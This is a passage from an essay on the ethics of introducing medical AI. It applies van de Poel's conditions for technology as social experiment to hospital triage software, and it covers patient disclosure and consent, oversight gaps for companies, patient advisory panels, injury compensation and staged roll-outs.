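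Van de Poel replied in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013) to what he took to be the objection, that his proposal replaces one question with another. The best defence of that replacement is in the framework he published two years later. All three of the research codes he studied require the benefits of an experiment to outweigh its risks. Van de Poel drops this requirement because weighing benefits against risks takes fairly accurate knowledge of both, which people usually lack for an experimental technology. He requires only that it be reasonable to expect benefits, and adds conditions on monitoring, proceeding in small steps and being able to stop.

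Whether a technology is acceptable and whether an experiment with it is acceptable can therefore have different answers. We may not yet know whether a ranking system is acceptable in emergency care, but a three-month test in one department, with a nurse checking every rank, may well be acceptable. Conversely, introducing a system into six departments overnight with no one keeping records would be a bad experiment, even if the system later turned out to be acceptable.

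A later critic of Peterson, writing in the same journal, defended the label for a different reason. The critic saw Peterson's use of President Truman and the atom bomb in his argument as proof of how strongly rhetoric influences which technologies people accept. That is a better reason to study how people talk about technology than to prefer the word "experiment", which is also loaded. Doorn and colleagues note that people often use it as a reproach, casting the subject as a guinea pig, whereas the Israeli official applied it to government policy.

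Peterson is right that the label does not settle whether a technology is acceptable. A hospital could also adopt all of van de Poel's conditions as a purchasing policy without mentioning experiments. The label is useful for finding conditions because it points to research ethics, a field in which people have worked for some eighty years on what they owe to those they expose to unknown risks. But each condition then needs its own justification. Kroes reaches a compatible conclusion when he advises caution in transferring moral principles, such as informed consent, from scientific experiments to new technologies.

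### From research codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel shares some of that caution. Martin and Schinzinger derived a requirement of informed consent directly from the label "experiment". He considers that requirement too narrow, and consent often impossible to obtain from everyone a technology affects. He looks instead for the principles behind such rules, and takes four from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. They are non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy (protecting people's own choices) and justice (the distribution of burdens and benefits, the protection of vulnerable groups and fair procedures).

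He checked whether these four principles cover the ethics of research on people by going through three codes article by article. The Nuremberg Code was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. The Helsinki Declaration contains the World Medical Association's principles for medical research. The Common Rule governs US government-funded research on people, and he used only its article on what an ethics board must check before approving a study. He labelled each article with one principle, then added others until the labels covered every obligation in the article.

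Nearly all the articles fitted the first four labels. The exceptions were some that only gave explanations and two that assigned a duty to a particular group of people, for which he added a fifth label, responsibility. He found no obligation of justice in the Nuremberg Code, probably because it was written in reaction to atrocities and has not been revised since. He concludes that even the basic principles of research ethics may develop over time.

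One person did the coding, using categories he already favoured, so the exercise shows that the four principles can accommodate the codes but not that they are the best way to organise them. He used the 2009 Common Rule and the 2013 Helsinki Declaration, both of which have newer versions.

Van de Poel then grouped the articles into 32 more specific obligations and asked what each would mean for a new technology. He changed some very little, such as the duties to monitor risks and to stop if necessary, and replaced others. Clinical researchers must avoid experiments that they expect to kill or disable someone, but people who introduce a new technology cannot rule out harms they do not know about. He therefore requires them to contain risks, proceed in small steps and stay flexible. The codes also call for qualified experimenters, but a new technology may have no single experimenter, so he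 requires a clear division of responsibilities among the engineers, companies, governments and users involved.

Eight of the 32 obligations have no counterpart in his framework, including the duties to register a study in a public database and to publish its results. Omitting these two makes sense for a framework that also covers nuclear power and sunscreen, but much less sense for medical AI. A hospital that tests ranking software could easily do both, though Lunde's search for registered trials suggests that few do. Anyone who applies the framework to medicine should add both duties.

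The table lists the sixteen conditions in shortened form. The last column shows who would have to act if a hospital group bought an AI system to rank its emergency patients.

| | Condition | Principle | Who has to act in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First exhaust other reasonable ways to learn about risks and benefits | Non-maleficence | Hospital and vendor |
| 2 | Monitor data and risks, with care for privacy | Non-maleficence | Hospital and vendor |
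| 3 | Be able and willing to adapt or stop | Non-maleficence | Hospital and vendor |
| 4 | Contain risks as far as is reasonable | Non-maleficence | Hospital |
| 5 | Scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more | Non-maleficence | Hospital |
| 6 | Keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in | Non-maleficence | Hospital and vendor |
| 7 | Do not weaken resilience, the ability to cope with surprises | Non-maleficence | Hospital |
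| 8 | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits | Beneficence | Hospital and vendor |
| 9 | Settle who runs, monitors, evaluates, changes and stops the experiment | Beneficence, responsibility | Hospital and vendor |
| 10 | Inform the subjects | Autonomy | Hospital |
| 11 | Obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies | Autonomy | Public authority |
| 12 | Give subjects influence over the design, conduct and end of the experiment | Autonomy | Hospital |
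| 13 | Let subjects withdraw | Autonomy | Hospital, but only in part |
| 14 | Leave out vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they benefit in particular | Justice | Hospital |
| 15 | Share hazards and benefits fairly | Justice | Hospital and public authority |
| 16 | Keep harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it | Justice | Hospital, vendor and public authority |

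Van de Poel regards the conditions as prima facie duties, which are binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides them. For example, a hospital might be justified in skipping some of the small steps if an epidemic overwhelmed every emergency department in the city. He also expects people to revise the conditions as they gain experience with them.

He does not want anyone to use the table as a checklist. He borrows a contrast from Sheila Jasanoff, who criticises "technologies of hubris", methods of prediction that promise control where there is great uncertainty, and recommends "technologies of humility" instead. He thinks a list that settled every case without further debate would be hubris too. Meeting fifteen conditions, or failing two, therefore does not settle whether a hospital is acting rightly.

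Because of this flexibility, a hospital that is keen to buy can always argue that the expected benefits outweigh the lack of public approval. Van de Poel does not rank the conditions or say how strong an overriding reason must be, and he leaves how to organise the debate for another article. Jan Bergen, whose work Doorn and colleagues summarise, is stricter about one condition. He considers an experiment responsible only if people can stop it and undo its consequences. He developed this view for the burial of nuclear waste, but in emergency care it would rule out almost anything new, because no one can undo a death that follows from a delay.

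### An example from the emergency department

Suppose the hospital group runs six emergency departments. The software ranks everyone in the waiting room by how urgently they need a doctor, using each patient's age, vital signs and the nurse's notes. A nurse confirms or changes each rank. The group can meet seven of the conditions on its own, though one of them only partly. Six more require the vendor's cooperation, and three require a public authority.

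The group can start in one department (condition 5) and limit the risk there (condition 4). For instance, nurses could write down their own ranking before they see the software's, and the rules could allow the software to raise a patient's priority but never to lower it. This raise-only rule protects patients less than it seems to, because moving one person up the queue makes somebody else wait longer.

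The shared queue also limits the right to withdraw (13). A patient can ask the nurse to rank her without the software, but her waiting time will still depend on how the software ranks everyone else. She could avoid its effects completely only by going to another hospital, which would be unwise for someone with chest pain.

Condition 7 comes from Aaron Wildavsky's argument that efforts to prevent expected risks can leave people less able to deal with unexpected ones. The group could therefore have nurses work some shifts without the software, so that the department can cope when it fails. To protect vulnerable patients (condition 14), the group could keep ordinary triage for small children and people who do not speak the local language until there is evidence that the software ranks them well, though excluding them permanently would prevent anyone from gathering that evidence.

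The group also has to inform people (10) and give them some influence (12), and this applies to its nurses as well as its patients. Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, applied the sixteen conditions to warehouses and treated the employees as the subjects of the experiment. They warn that unequal power can make employees feel pressured into things their contracts do not mention. They also cite workplace observations of operators having to help semi-autonomous robots, which could leave them doing the robot's job as well as their own. A nurse who must assess each patient and then check the software's opinion could end up in the same position. A panel of nurses and patients with the power to demand changes would give both groups a say.

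The group needs the vendor's help to meet four of the conditions. The group can test the software silently on its own patients (1), but the vendor knows which hospitals' records the software was trained on and how well it performed there. Proper monitoring requires both the group's knowledge of what happened to its patients and the vendor's knowledge of when the code changed (2). The group can switch the software off but probably cannot repair it (3). The vendor should also be able to explain why the sickest patients would see a doctor sooner (8), because even a perfect ranking of patients achieves little when no doctor is free.

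Whether the set-up stays flexible depends largely on the contract (6). Doorn and colleagues describe Lotte Asveld's study of biofuels in the European Union as a warning. First-generation biofuels were initially seen as sustainable, but by the time they became controversial, many member states had an economic interest in them and fiercely resisted a change of policy. A ten-year contract could put the hospital group in a similar position. The contract should also state who is responsible for what (9), including who may turn off the software at night.

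The hospital group cannot meet the condition of approval by a democratically legitimate body (11) on its own. Van de Poel derives this condition from the duty to submit research to an ethics committee, but a committee appointed by a private hospital group has little democratic legitimacy. A health ministry, an elected local council or a regulator with a mandate from parliament would be a better candidate. However, a regulator that has approved the software may have assessed only the product, and not the group's plan for introducing it.

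The group can compare waiting times between different kinds of patients in its own departments, but it cannot see whether hospitals in poor districts across the country are testing early versions that later benefit richer districts (15). Someone with a national view has to check that. Compensation (16) is also hard to arrange privately. The group and the vendor can agree on who pays, but a family would still have trouble proving that a wrong rank caused a death. A public scheme could pay without such proof.

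The group may therefore do everything it can and still fail to meet three conditions. It would be unreasonable to forbid a cautious test in one department because no national compensation scheme exists. The lack of a scheme is much harder to excuse once all six departments depend on the software and nurses have stopped checking its rankings.

### Demands that rise with automation

Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, have worked out a way to scale the demands, though for schools and universities rather than medicine. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (2025) combines the sixteen conditions with a model of six levels of automation, which education researchers had borrowed from the vehicle industry. The method is meant for researchers and ethics committees to apply to a concrete proposal. At level 2, the software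 supplies information while the teacher keeps full control. From level 4, the teacher sometimes leaves oversight to the software. At level 6, the software controls all tasks.

The first procedure Dekker and colleagues propose is gradual testing. Researchers begin with prototypes in a controlled setting, then run a field experiment, and then repeat it with a representative sample. Dekker and colleagues recommend these stages for software at the lower levels and would make them compulsory from level 4.

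The second procedure is detecting risks and side effects. At every level, researchers need a plan for handling data and have to look for side effects. At levels 2 and 3, it is enough if students and teachers can easily report problems. From level 4, researchers must actively ask about problems, with additional consent from participants, because they are taking over oversight that the teacher no longer provides.

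The third procedure applies equally at levels 2 to 6. Before the experiment, the researchers publicly register how they expect the software to work, who is responsible for what and when they will stop. Dekker and colleagues call this "explainability and severity". A severe test is one that a useless product would probably fail.

The last procedure is democratic oversight. For software at level 2, an ethics committee and a local council of students and professionals are enough. From level 3, either body can refer a proposal to a public committee, and at level 6 they must. This follows the American biosafety system, in which local committees can refer high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. Existing research institutions could carry out the first three procedures, but most countries would have to create the public committee.

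Nobody has tested the procedures in practice. Dekker and colleagues admit that researchers may see them as another burden, and that the six levels are too crude to capture every difference between products.

Much of this would transfer easily to clinics. The gradual testing was adapted from drug development, and hospitals already have ethics committees and incident reporting systems. The distinction at level 4 is also useful because it separates ranking software that makes suggestions to a nurse from software that reorders the queue by itself.

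However, the level of automation is a poor measure of danger in medicine. A ranking system that only advises a nurse is less automated than a scribe that writes whole notes by itself, but one bad suggestion on a busy night can kill someone, while a doctor can correct a note the next day. The levels also don't measure how much control people have in practice. A nurse who has ten seconds for each rank is formally in control, but may just be accepting the software's suggestions. Clinics would need a second scale for how serious and how reversible an error is, and they would have to measure how often nurses overrule the software.

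The demand for an explanation also needs adjusting. Dekker and colleagues consider the benefits of educational software unreliable until someone can explain them, because a correlation may look like an effect. Hansson holds that a well-run action-guiding experiment shows whether something works, regardless of the theory behind it. His position is more convincing in a hospital with enough patients for a randomised trial, since random assignment deals with misleading correlations. An explanation becomes important afterwards, when staff at a second hospital with different patients and staffing have to judge whether to expect the same result.

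The greatest obstacle is that the procedures begin only when a researcher submits a proposal. A hospital that buys ranking software as ordinary equipment submits no proposal, so no ethics committee sees the plan and no one can refer it to a public body. Dekker and colleagues see the same gap in education, where companies can release products without such review. They suggest that governments could require trials even after release, and that schools should ask for reliable evidence of benefits and side effects before buying. A hospital group could make the same demand of its vendors, and it would have more bargaining power than most schools because it has six emergency departments to equip.

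## What is owed to the patients who take part?

A hospital that buys AI as ordinary equipment usually avoids ethics review because the purchase counts as care or quality improvement rather than research. A research project may use the same software and carry the same risk.

### The line between research and care

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the place where it was gathered. Human research needs approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, and normally the informed consent of every participant. Quality improvement, in which a hospital measures and adjusts its own practice, usually needs neither. The Belmont Report, published by a US national commission in 1979, gave the classic reason for the difference. Doctors who treat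 a patient act only for her benefit, while researchers also want to learn something that will help others, so a patient who takes part in research needs protection against being used.

An AI roll-out can count as either quality improvement or research. Suppose a hospital buys a new sepsis score. If it turns the score on in every ward at once and counts the alerts for its own managers, that is quality improvement. If it starts the wards in random order to measure the effect on deaths and share the result with other hospitals, that is research. Nurses see the same alerts either way, but the research plan involves far more paperwork.

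Research does not always require consent. US rules let a committee waive it when a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and does not harm the participants' rights or welfare. A study of alerts that reach a whole ward may well need such a waiver.

Oddly, a hospital can adopt a checklist for inserting catheters without anyone's permission, but may need ethics review if it also measures the results. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported that infections fell by up to 66% in Michigan's intensive care units after staff adopted a few simple precautions, such as washing their hands. In 2007, the federal Office for Human Research Protections decided that the project was research and should have had proper ethics review, with either consent or a formal waiver. Data collection stopped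 until the office let the work continue a few months later.

### What patients say they want

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

| Task done with AI | Provider should tell patients | Provider need not | Not sure |
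|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

Many respondents wanted a say as well as information. Of those surveyed, 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, 63% wanted more say, and only 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

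In the Pew survey, only 16% of respondents believed that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were unsure. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares this with the American Medical Association's figure of 81% for physicians who use AI. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the 81% includes 9% who were not sure which uses their practices had adopted, and a doctor who asks an AI to summarise research before a visit may never mention it. *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (Digital Health News) reports a similar gap in a British survey by the Patients Association. Almost half of respondents thought AI had played a part in their care, but only 10% said anyone had clearly told them. The survey had only 243 responses, so it is much weaker evidence than Pew's.

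Survey evidence on how comfortable people are with medical AI is less settled. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports in its full title that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, November 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, as long as a human oversaw it.

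Respondents gave up nothing by saying that hospitals should disclose more, and they might answer differently if each notice took a minute of a fifteen-minute appointment. But more than half wanted to know even about AI used for scheduling, which undermines the common argument that patients needn't be told because they regard AI as just another piece of office equipment.

### How much to ask, and how much to tell

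The most demanding position is that a hospital needs consent for each use of AI. The best argument for it is that patients bear the risk and may weigh it differently from the hospital. A doctor can describe the odds of an established treatment but often can't do so for a new AI system, so the justification for using it has to rest more on the patient's agreement. Susannah Rose, a bioethicist whom Kusterbeck interviewed, would have hospitals seek consent in advance only for some tools, those that make decisions separately from a human or whose suggestions would significantly change the treatment plan. The level of clinical risk also matters, but she thinks the hospital may not need to notify anyone if nothing in a patient's care changes.

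Asking patients to consent to every tool would quickly become unworkable. An emergency department that sees 200 people a day and spends five minutes per person on consent for one tool would need almost 17 hours of staff time daily. Many patients with sepsis are too confused to consent, and a trial that left them out would provide little evidence about the people the score is meant for.

Disclosure with a right to refuse is less work for staff than asking each patient for consent. The hospital tells everyone, and only patients who object have to do anything. This works best for an AI scribe, because the doctor can turn off the microphone and type the notes instead. The right means less when refusing leads to a longer wait or a less careful reading of a scan.

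*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a law review note, proposes a duty to disclose AI's role once it becomes a meaningful participant in a diagnosis or treatment decision, but gives patients neither a veto nor a right to a human-only pathway. The note builds on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 US case which held that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as relevant when one surgeon replaces another or a trainee takes part. The analogy with AI works well for software that shapes what a radiologist sees first. But a patient who learns that another surgeon will operate can still postpone the operation, while under the note's proposal a patient who learns that AI is involved could not insist on care without it.

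A third approach relies on general notice and institutional review. Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) developed it in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, meaning a system that constantly studies its own care and uses the results to improve it. They reject the idea that the distinction between research and care reflects a difference in risk, since ordinary treatment can be dangerous and poorly supported while a study can be harmless. They replace this distinction with seven obligations, including respecting patients' rights and dignity, giving each patient the best care, avoiding non-clinical burdens such as loss of privacy, and reducing health inequalities. Patients also have an obligation to contribute to the common purpose of improving care, because they benefit from what hospitals learned from earlier patients.

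In *Informed Consent, Comparative Effectiveness, and Learning Health Care* (2014), Faden, Beauchamp and Kass concluded that some low-risk randomised comparisons of widely used treatments could go ahead without the usual written consent, provided that the health system informs and involves its patients. Their conclusion fits a comparison of two established blood pressure drugs better than it fits a new AI system, which may have no record of safe use. The duty to contribute also depends on somebody learning from it, so a hospital that uses a sepsis score without recording the results cannot claim that its patients have a duty to take part.

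Some tools may need no disclosure. Doctors have long used automatic electrocardiogram interpretation without telling patients, and they remain responsible for the diagnosis. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), by Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford, warns against telling patients about every tool. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they consider this impractical and think it may overwhelm patients and erode trust. They would decide whether to tell patients based on the risk of physical harm and how far patients can act on the information. Even where a hospital need not tell individual patients about a tool, they want it to be open as an organisation about the AI it uses and to involve patients in governing that AI.

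Awkwardly, the second factor lets a hospital tell patients less if it gives them less choice. Neither factor directly measures how much experience anyone has with the tool, although the experimental view of technology suggests that this should matter a great deal. A hospital could reasonably tell patients about a sepsis score during the score's first year on the wards and stop once it has good local results. It would then be telling patients mainly that the tool is on trial, and only secondarily that it uses AI.

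US law largely leaves hospitals to decide whether to tell patients that AI is used in their care. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics for *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current consent doctrine does not necessarily impose a duty to disclose AI in most cases. Knutsson's *AI disclosure in healthcare* (January 2026) notes that no single federal law requires broad disclosure. *Should Physicians Disclose the Use of AI to Patients?* (2026), from the insurer PICA, tells doctors that they may increasingly have to disclose, depending on the use and on where they practise. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that professional bodies have not filled the gap and that health systems are writing their own rules.

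Hospital leaders still disagree about those rules. In September 2026, Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, the chief executive of the company K Health and a cardiologist from the federal research agency ARPA-H debated whether hospitals should disclose AI use at all (Bruce, 2026, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*). UC San Diego Health had already debated this internally over a tool from Epic that drafts its doctors' replies to patients' messages. Some members of its AI committee doubted that a notice was necessary, because doctors take other shortcuts when they write and a notice could worry patients. The committee nevertheless chose disclosure (Becker's Hospital Review, *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*). Each such message now includes a line stating that software generated part of it and that a named doctor reviewed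 and edited it. The line takes the doctor no time to add, so burden is a much weaker objection to disclosure than to consent.

### Koko and the companies outside the rules

Koko is an online platform where people in mental distress receive supportive messages from volunteers. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that the company had used GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, to help volunteers write to about 4,000 people. Recipients rated the messages highly, but the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them.

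Emma Bedor Hiland, a communications scholar, objected in The Hastings Center's *ChatGPT in the Clinic?* that Koko had enrolled people in a study without their consent or any chance to opt out. They had come to the platform for human contact and had not received it. Morris answered the first criticism by saying that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge and that using the feature was voluntary. The two accounts conflict on what recipients knew beforehand. Nobody disputes that Koko could run the test without asking an outside ethics committee. A university team would have had to submit a protocol first.

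Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that this difference is unjustified. He considers four possible moral grounds for requiring external ethics review of some research but not other research: risk, setting, purpose and professional role. Unregulated tests can also do serious harm, as when an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian. The setting is often the same, and purposes overlap because universities also develop products and companies also do research out of curiosity. He is less sure about professional roles, but objects that if special duties bind only the professions that accept them, the heaviest demands fall on those most willing to bear them.

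Mollen adds that unequal rules encourage evasion. In a study published in 2014, Facebook changed the number of positive and negative posts that some users saw, to see whether this affected what they wrote. Cornell University researchers then worked with the results, and their ethics board decided that no review was necessary because the data already existed. Mollen does not accuse them of planning to avoid review, but he points out that others could do so deliberately. A hospital and an AI vendor could divide a project in the same way, with the vendor running the test and the hospital's researchers analysing the data.

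Mollen wants equal demands on both kinds of research. He admits that his two arguments would equally support relaxing the rules for universities, and that there is little evidence on whether ethics rules prevent harm. He thinks the case for raising the lower standard is stronger but does not make it in the article. He suggests as a model the conditions that the European Union's AI Act sets for testing high-risk systems in the real world. They include informed consent, a plan submitted to the authorities, public registration, a time limit and outputs that people can reverse or disregard. He warns that these conditions are demanding and might be disproportionate for some tests.

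### People object to the comparison

*Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) gives a reason to worry about the effects such demands might have. It reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from catheters. Some participants read that he would have the safety steps printed on doctors' badges, and others that he would hang them on a poster in the treatment room. Another group read that he would randomly assign patients to one or the other, then adopt whichever worked better for everyone. People often judged the experiment inappropriate even though they found it appropriate to impose either measure on everyone without testing it.

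The pattern held across nine areas, from health care to the design of self-driving vehicles, and was as strong among more educated people and relevant professionals. No single explanation accounted for all of it, but one factor was a belief that people must consent to a policy applied to half a population but not to one applied to everyone. Some participants also seemed to think that experts already know what works, or ought to.

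Other researchers dispute how general the effect is. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. On that reading, people object to an experiment because it exposes someone to an option they dislike. Heck and colleagues (2020) replied with studies in which the same participants rated both the policies and the experiment, and many rated the experiment below either policy. All of this research measured reactions to short hypothetical scenarios, and a patient who knows the hospital and its staff may react differently.

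The findings don't refute Mollen, because he is asking what researchers owe, and a widely shared objection can still be mistaken. But they expose a gap in his proposal. Equal rules for all researchers give a company another reason to skip testing if it needs consent, registration and an approved plan to test its chatbot on 4,000 people, but none of these to release it to four million. Koko drew its criticism after reporting what it had tried. A competitor that put GPT-3 into its product and measured nothing would probably have drawn less criticism. The duties therefore need to apply whenever people are exposed to unknown effects, whether or not anybody is collecting data.

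Hospitals can apply this when they word notices to patients. A notice that reads "We are running an experiment with AI on this ward" leaves out the alternative, which is often to use the same software everywhere without checking whether it helps. Patients need to know that to judge the trial fairly.

### Can a patient withdraw?

Research participants may normally leave a study at any time without penalty. In ordinary care, how easily a patient could opt out of AI depends on the system. A doctor can switch off an AI scribe for one visit. A radiology department could read one patient's scans without AI, if its software lets staff exclude individual scans and a radiologist has time. A sepsis score is much harder to avoid, because it runs inside the record system that the hospital needs for the patient's prescriptions and test results.

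A hospital could offer a patient partial withdrawal by hiding the model's score from staff or keeping her data out of later tuning. Neither step would remove her records from a model that the maker has already trained, or restore the checks that nurses dropped when the score was introduced. Without those checks, hiding the score could be dangerous. A right to withdraw therefore depends on the hospital maintaining its older way of working, which costs money that the purchaser may have hoped to save.

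HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives patients little say in how a hospital uses their records for treatment and its own operations. The hospital generally does not need their permission, and it usually does not have to agree if they ask for restrictions.

Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, concludes more generally that people who test technology in places where others live their ordinary lives often cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the test. He still wants ethical rules and independent oversight for such tests, but thinks they cannot come entirely from existing research ethics. This goes further than his earlier article, which looked mainly at extending existing protections. He also agrees with van de Poel, who asks for approval by legitimate bodies and influence for the people affected because individual consent so often cannot be obtained.

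### Patients on the committee

Stanford Health Care has tried to give patients such influence. Its ethics laboratory for AI, HEAL-AI, assesses tools that staff propose to introduce. Ten patients joined its patient panel in autumn 2024, according to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, and Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports 14 members. They receive training in the basics of AI and payment for their time. For each assessment, a focus group of four gets a plain-English description of the tool, including what is known about its performance and why staff want it, and discusses possible problems in a video call. Ethicists then combine the group's views with those of clinicians and developers in a report for the hospital's leaders, and the whole panel can suggest changes to the draft.

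STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (2026) brought the panel to wider attention in May. It described one member, Eric Gries, who had cared for his wife through an artificial heart pump and a heart transplant, and later for his brother-in-law after another transplant. People with that much experience of a hospital can see where a tool will disrupt care. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* lists missed diagnoses, too many alerts and blood draws in the middle of the night among the issues that patients helped to raise.

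After a year, Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, judged the panel feasible and valuable, and found that it did not delay assessments. Two of the four writers were patients on the panel and the other two run the laboratory, so they were judging a project they took part in. Nobody has yet compared tools that went through the panel with tools that did not. The panel gives advice, mainly before a tool is introduced. It does not audit tools already in use and has no power to stop them.

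Mayo Clinic has a similar board of patients and community members, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. Mello and colleagues write that hospitals elsewhere in the United States largely leave patients out.

Recruiting members for these panels through advocacy groups tends to attract people who understand health information and are at ease with technology, as *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* warns. Stanford drew its members from an existing programme for patients and families. They vary in age, ethnicity and health, but all had the time and confidence to volunteer. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* adds that very ill people and their carers are often least able to take part. The emergency physician Uché Blackstock, interviewed for KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026),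 wants communities to shape the governance of the tools meant to serve them, alongside regulators and review boards. For a sepsis score, that would include people who arrive at the emergency department without a regular doctor and who would rarely join a hospital's volunteer programme.

### Who goes first, who benefits and who pays

Van de Poel's condition of a fair distribution is difficult to apply because early access to medical AI can be either a burden or a privilege. If a new image reader misses cancers, its first patients are harmed and everyone else learns from it. If it finds more of them, patients at hospitals that cannot afford it go without the benefit. Nobody knows beforehand which group will be better off, so a health system should at least avoid always giving the same people untested tools first and proven tools last.

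Some medical AI trials take place in poorer countries. Clinicians in Nairobi, for example, have tested an AI tool that checks their notes, as Kim (2026) reported in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The case for such trials is strong, because results from California may not hold in a Kenyan clinic. But a company could choose a country for its low costs and light oversight, then sell the product mainly elsewhere. Under the 2016 research guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, research in places with few resources should respond to local health needs, and sponsors should plan to make a successful product available there. For software, that means agreeing before the trial what the clinics will pay afterwards and who will maintain the tool.

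Protection against the cost of injury is patchy even in formal research. The Common Rule does not require compensation. It only requires that participants in studies with more than minimal risk be told whether any is available. EU medical device law does require member states to have systems for compensating people injured in clinical investigations. Neither rule helps a patient injured by software that her hospital introduced as ordinary equipment rather than as part of a study. She would normally have to sue the hospital for negligence or the maker for a defective product.

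The EU is making the second route easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient still has to go to court, and accurate software that nurses misunderstand may not count as defective.

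The United States uses a different model for vaccines. Since 1988, a fund financed by a small tax on each dose has paid for certain injuries without requiring proof of fault. If an injury is on an official list and begins within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Medical AI would fit this model less easily because its harms are harder to attribute. A severe allergic reaction minutes after an injection was probably caused by the vaccine, but a late sepsis diagnosis may not be the software's fault, since patients died of late diagnoses long before hospitals had sepsis scores. A fund could instead cover anyone whom the software wrongly rated as low-risk during its trial period and who then suffered a listed harm. It would pay some people whom the software had not made worse off. It would also need a record of what the software showed for each patient and what the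 staff did next, which a hospital would not have if it introduced the tool without monitoring.

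## How can medical AI be introduced in stages?

A staged roll-out introduces a system in steps of growing reach or autonomy, and each step depends on the results of the one before. Van de Poel's conditions require a hospital to contain risks and scale up deliberately, but they do not specify how large the steps should be or what result justifies the next one. Researchers who evaluate medical software have worked out more specific sequences. A typical one starts with tests on past data and a check on the hospital's own records, followed by a silent trial, supervised use by a few clinicians, a controlled comparison across sites, and then wider use.

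### Where the sequence comes from

The idea of staged introduction is almost as old as medical decision software. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) describes an eight-step process that Shortliffe and Davis set out in 1975. Developers were to test a system's performance, then try it in a prototype of the real setting, and then release it only after studies of its usefulness on a large scale.

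Later schemes borrow from drug trials. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposed phases for AI modelled on those trials. In 2025, You and colleagues proposed four phases (safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring), according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026). In drug research, efficacy means that a treatment works under favourable conditions, and effectiveness that it works in ordinary practice. Fosset and colleagues propose five phases for software that predicts risks: development on past data, a feasibility test, a pilot at one centre, a randomised trial at several centres, and monitoring. Low-risk software that already has stable results from other sites may skip the pilot and the trial.

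*From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) offers another model for AI, adapted from a framework that surgeons use to evaluate new operations. Saini and colleagues reject fixed patient numbers for each stage, because there may be no evidence from live use even for an algorithm trained on millions of old records. They suggest what to measure at each stage but leave the thresholds to whoever runs the study. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists five more staged frameworks from 2019 to 2022, one of them with 27 sub-steps. The frameworks differ more in how finely they divide the stages than in the order of the stages.

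Suppose the hospital group with six emergency departments wants to introduce its ranking software this way. The table shows one possible plan, with invented numbers.

| Stage | Patients and sites | What the software does | Result that opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Old visits at the vendor's hospitals | Ranks past patients | It finds the sickest patients at least as reliably as nurses did |
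| Local validation | 50,000 old visits to the group's own departments | Ranks past patients | The same result in every department and every large group of patients |
| Silent trial | Everyone who arrives over three months | Ranks current patients, but nobody who treats them sees the ranks | The result holds on live data, and each rank is ready within a minute |
| Supervised use | Adults without life-threatening symptoms in one department, with ten trained nurses | Suggests a rank after the nurse has chosen her own | No serious harm from a rank, and nurses reject most of the wrong ones |
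| Controlled comparison | All adults in six departments, which start in random order | Suggests a rank, which a nurse confirms or changes | The sickest patients see a doctor sooner, and no group comes to more harm |
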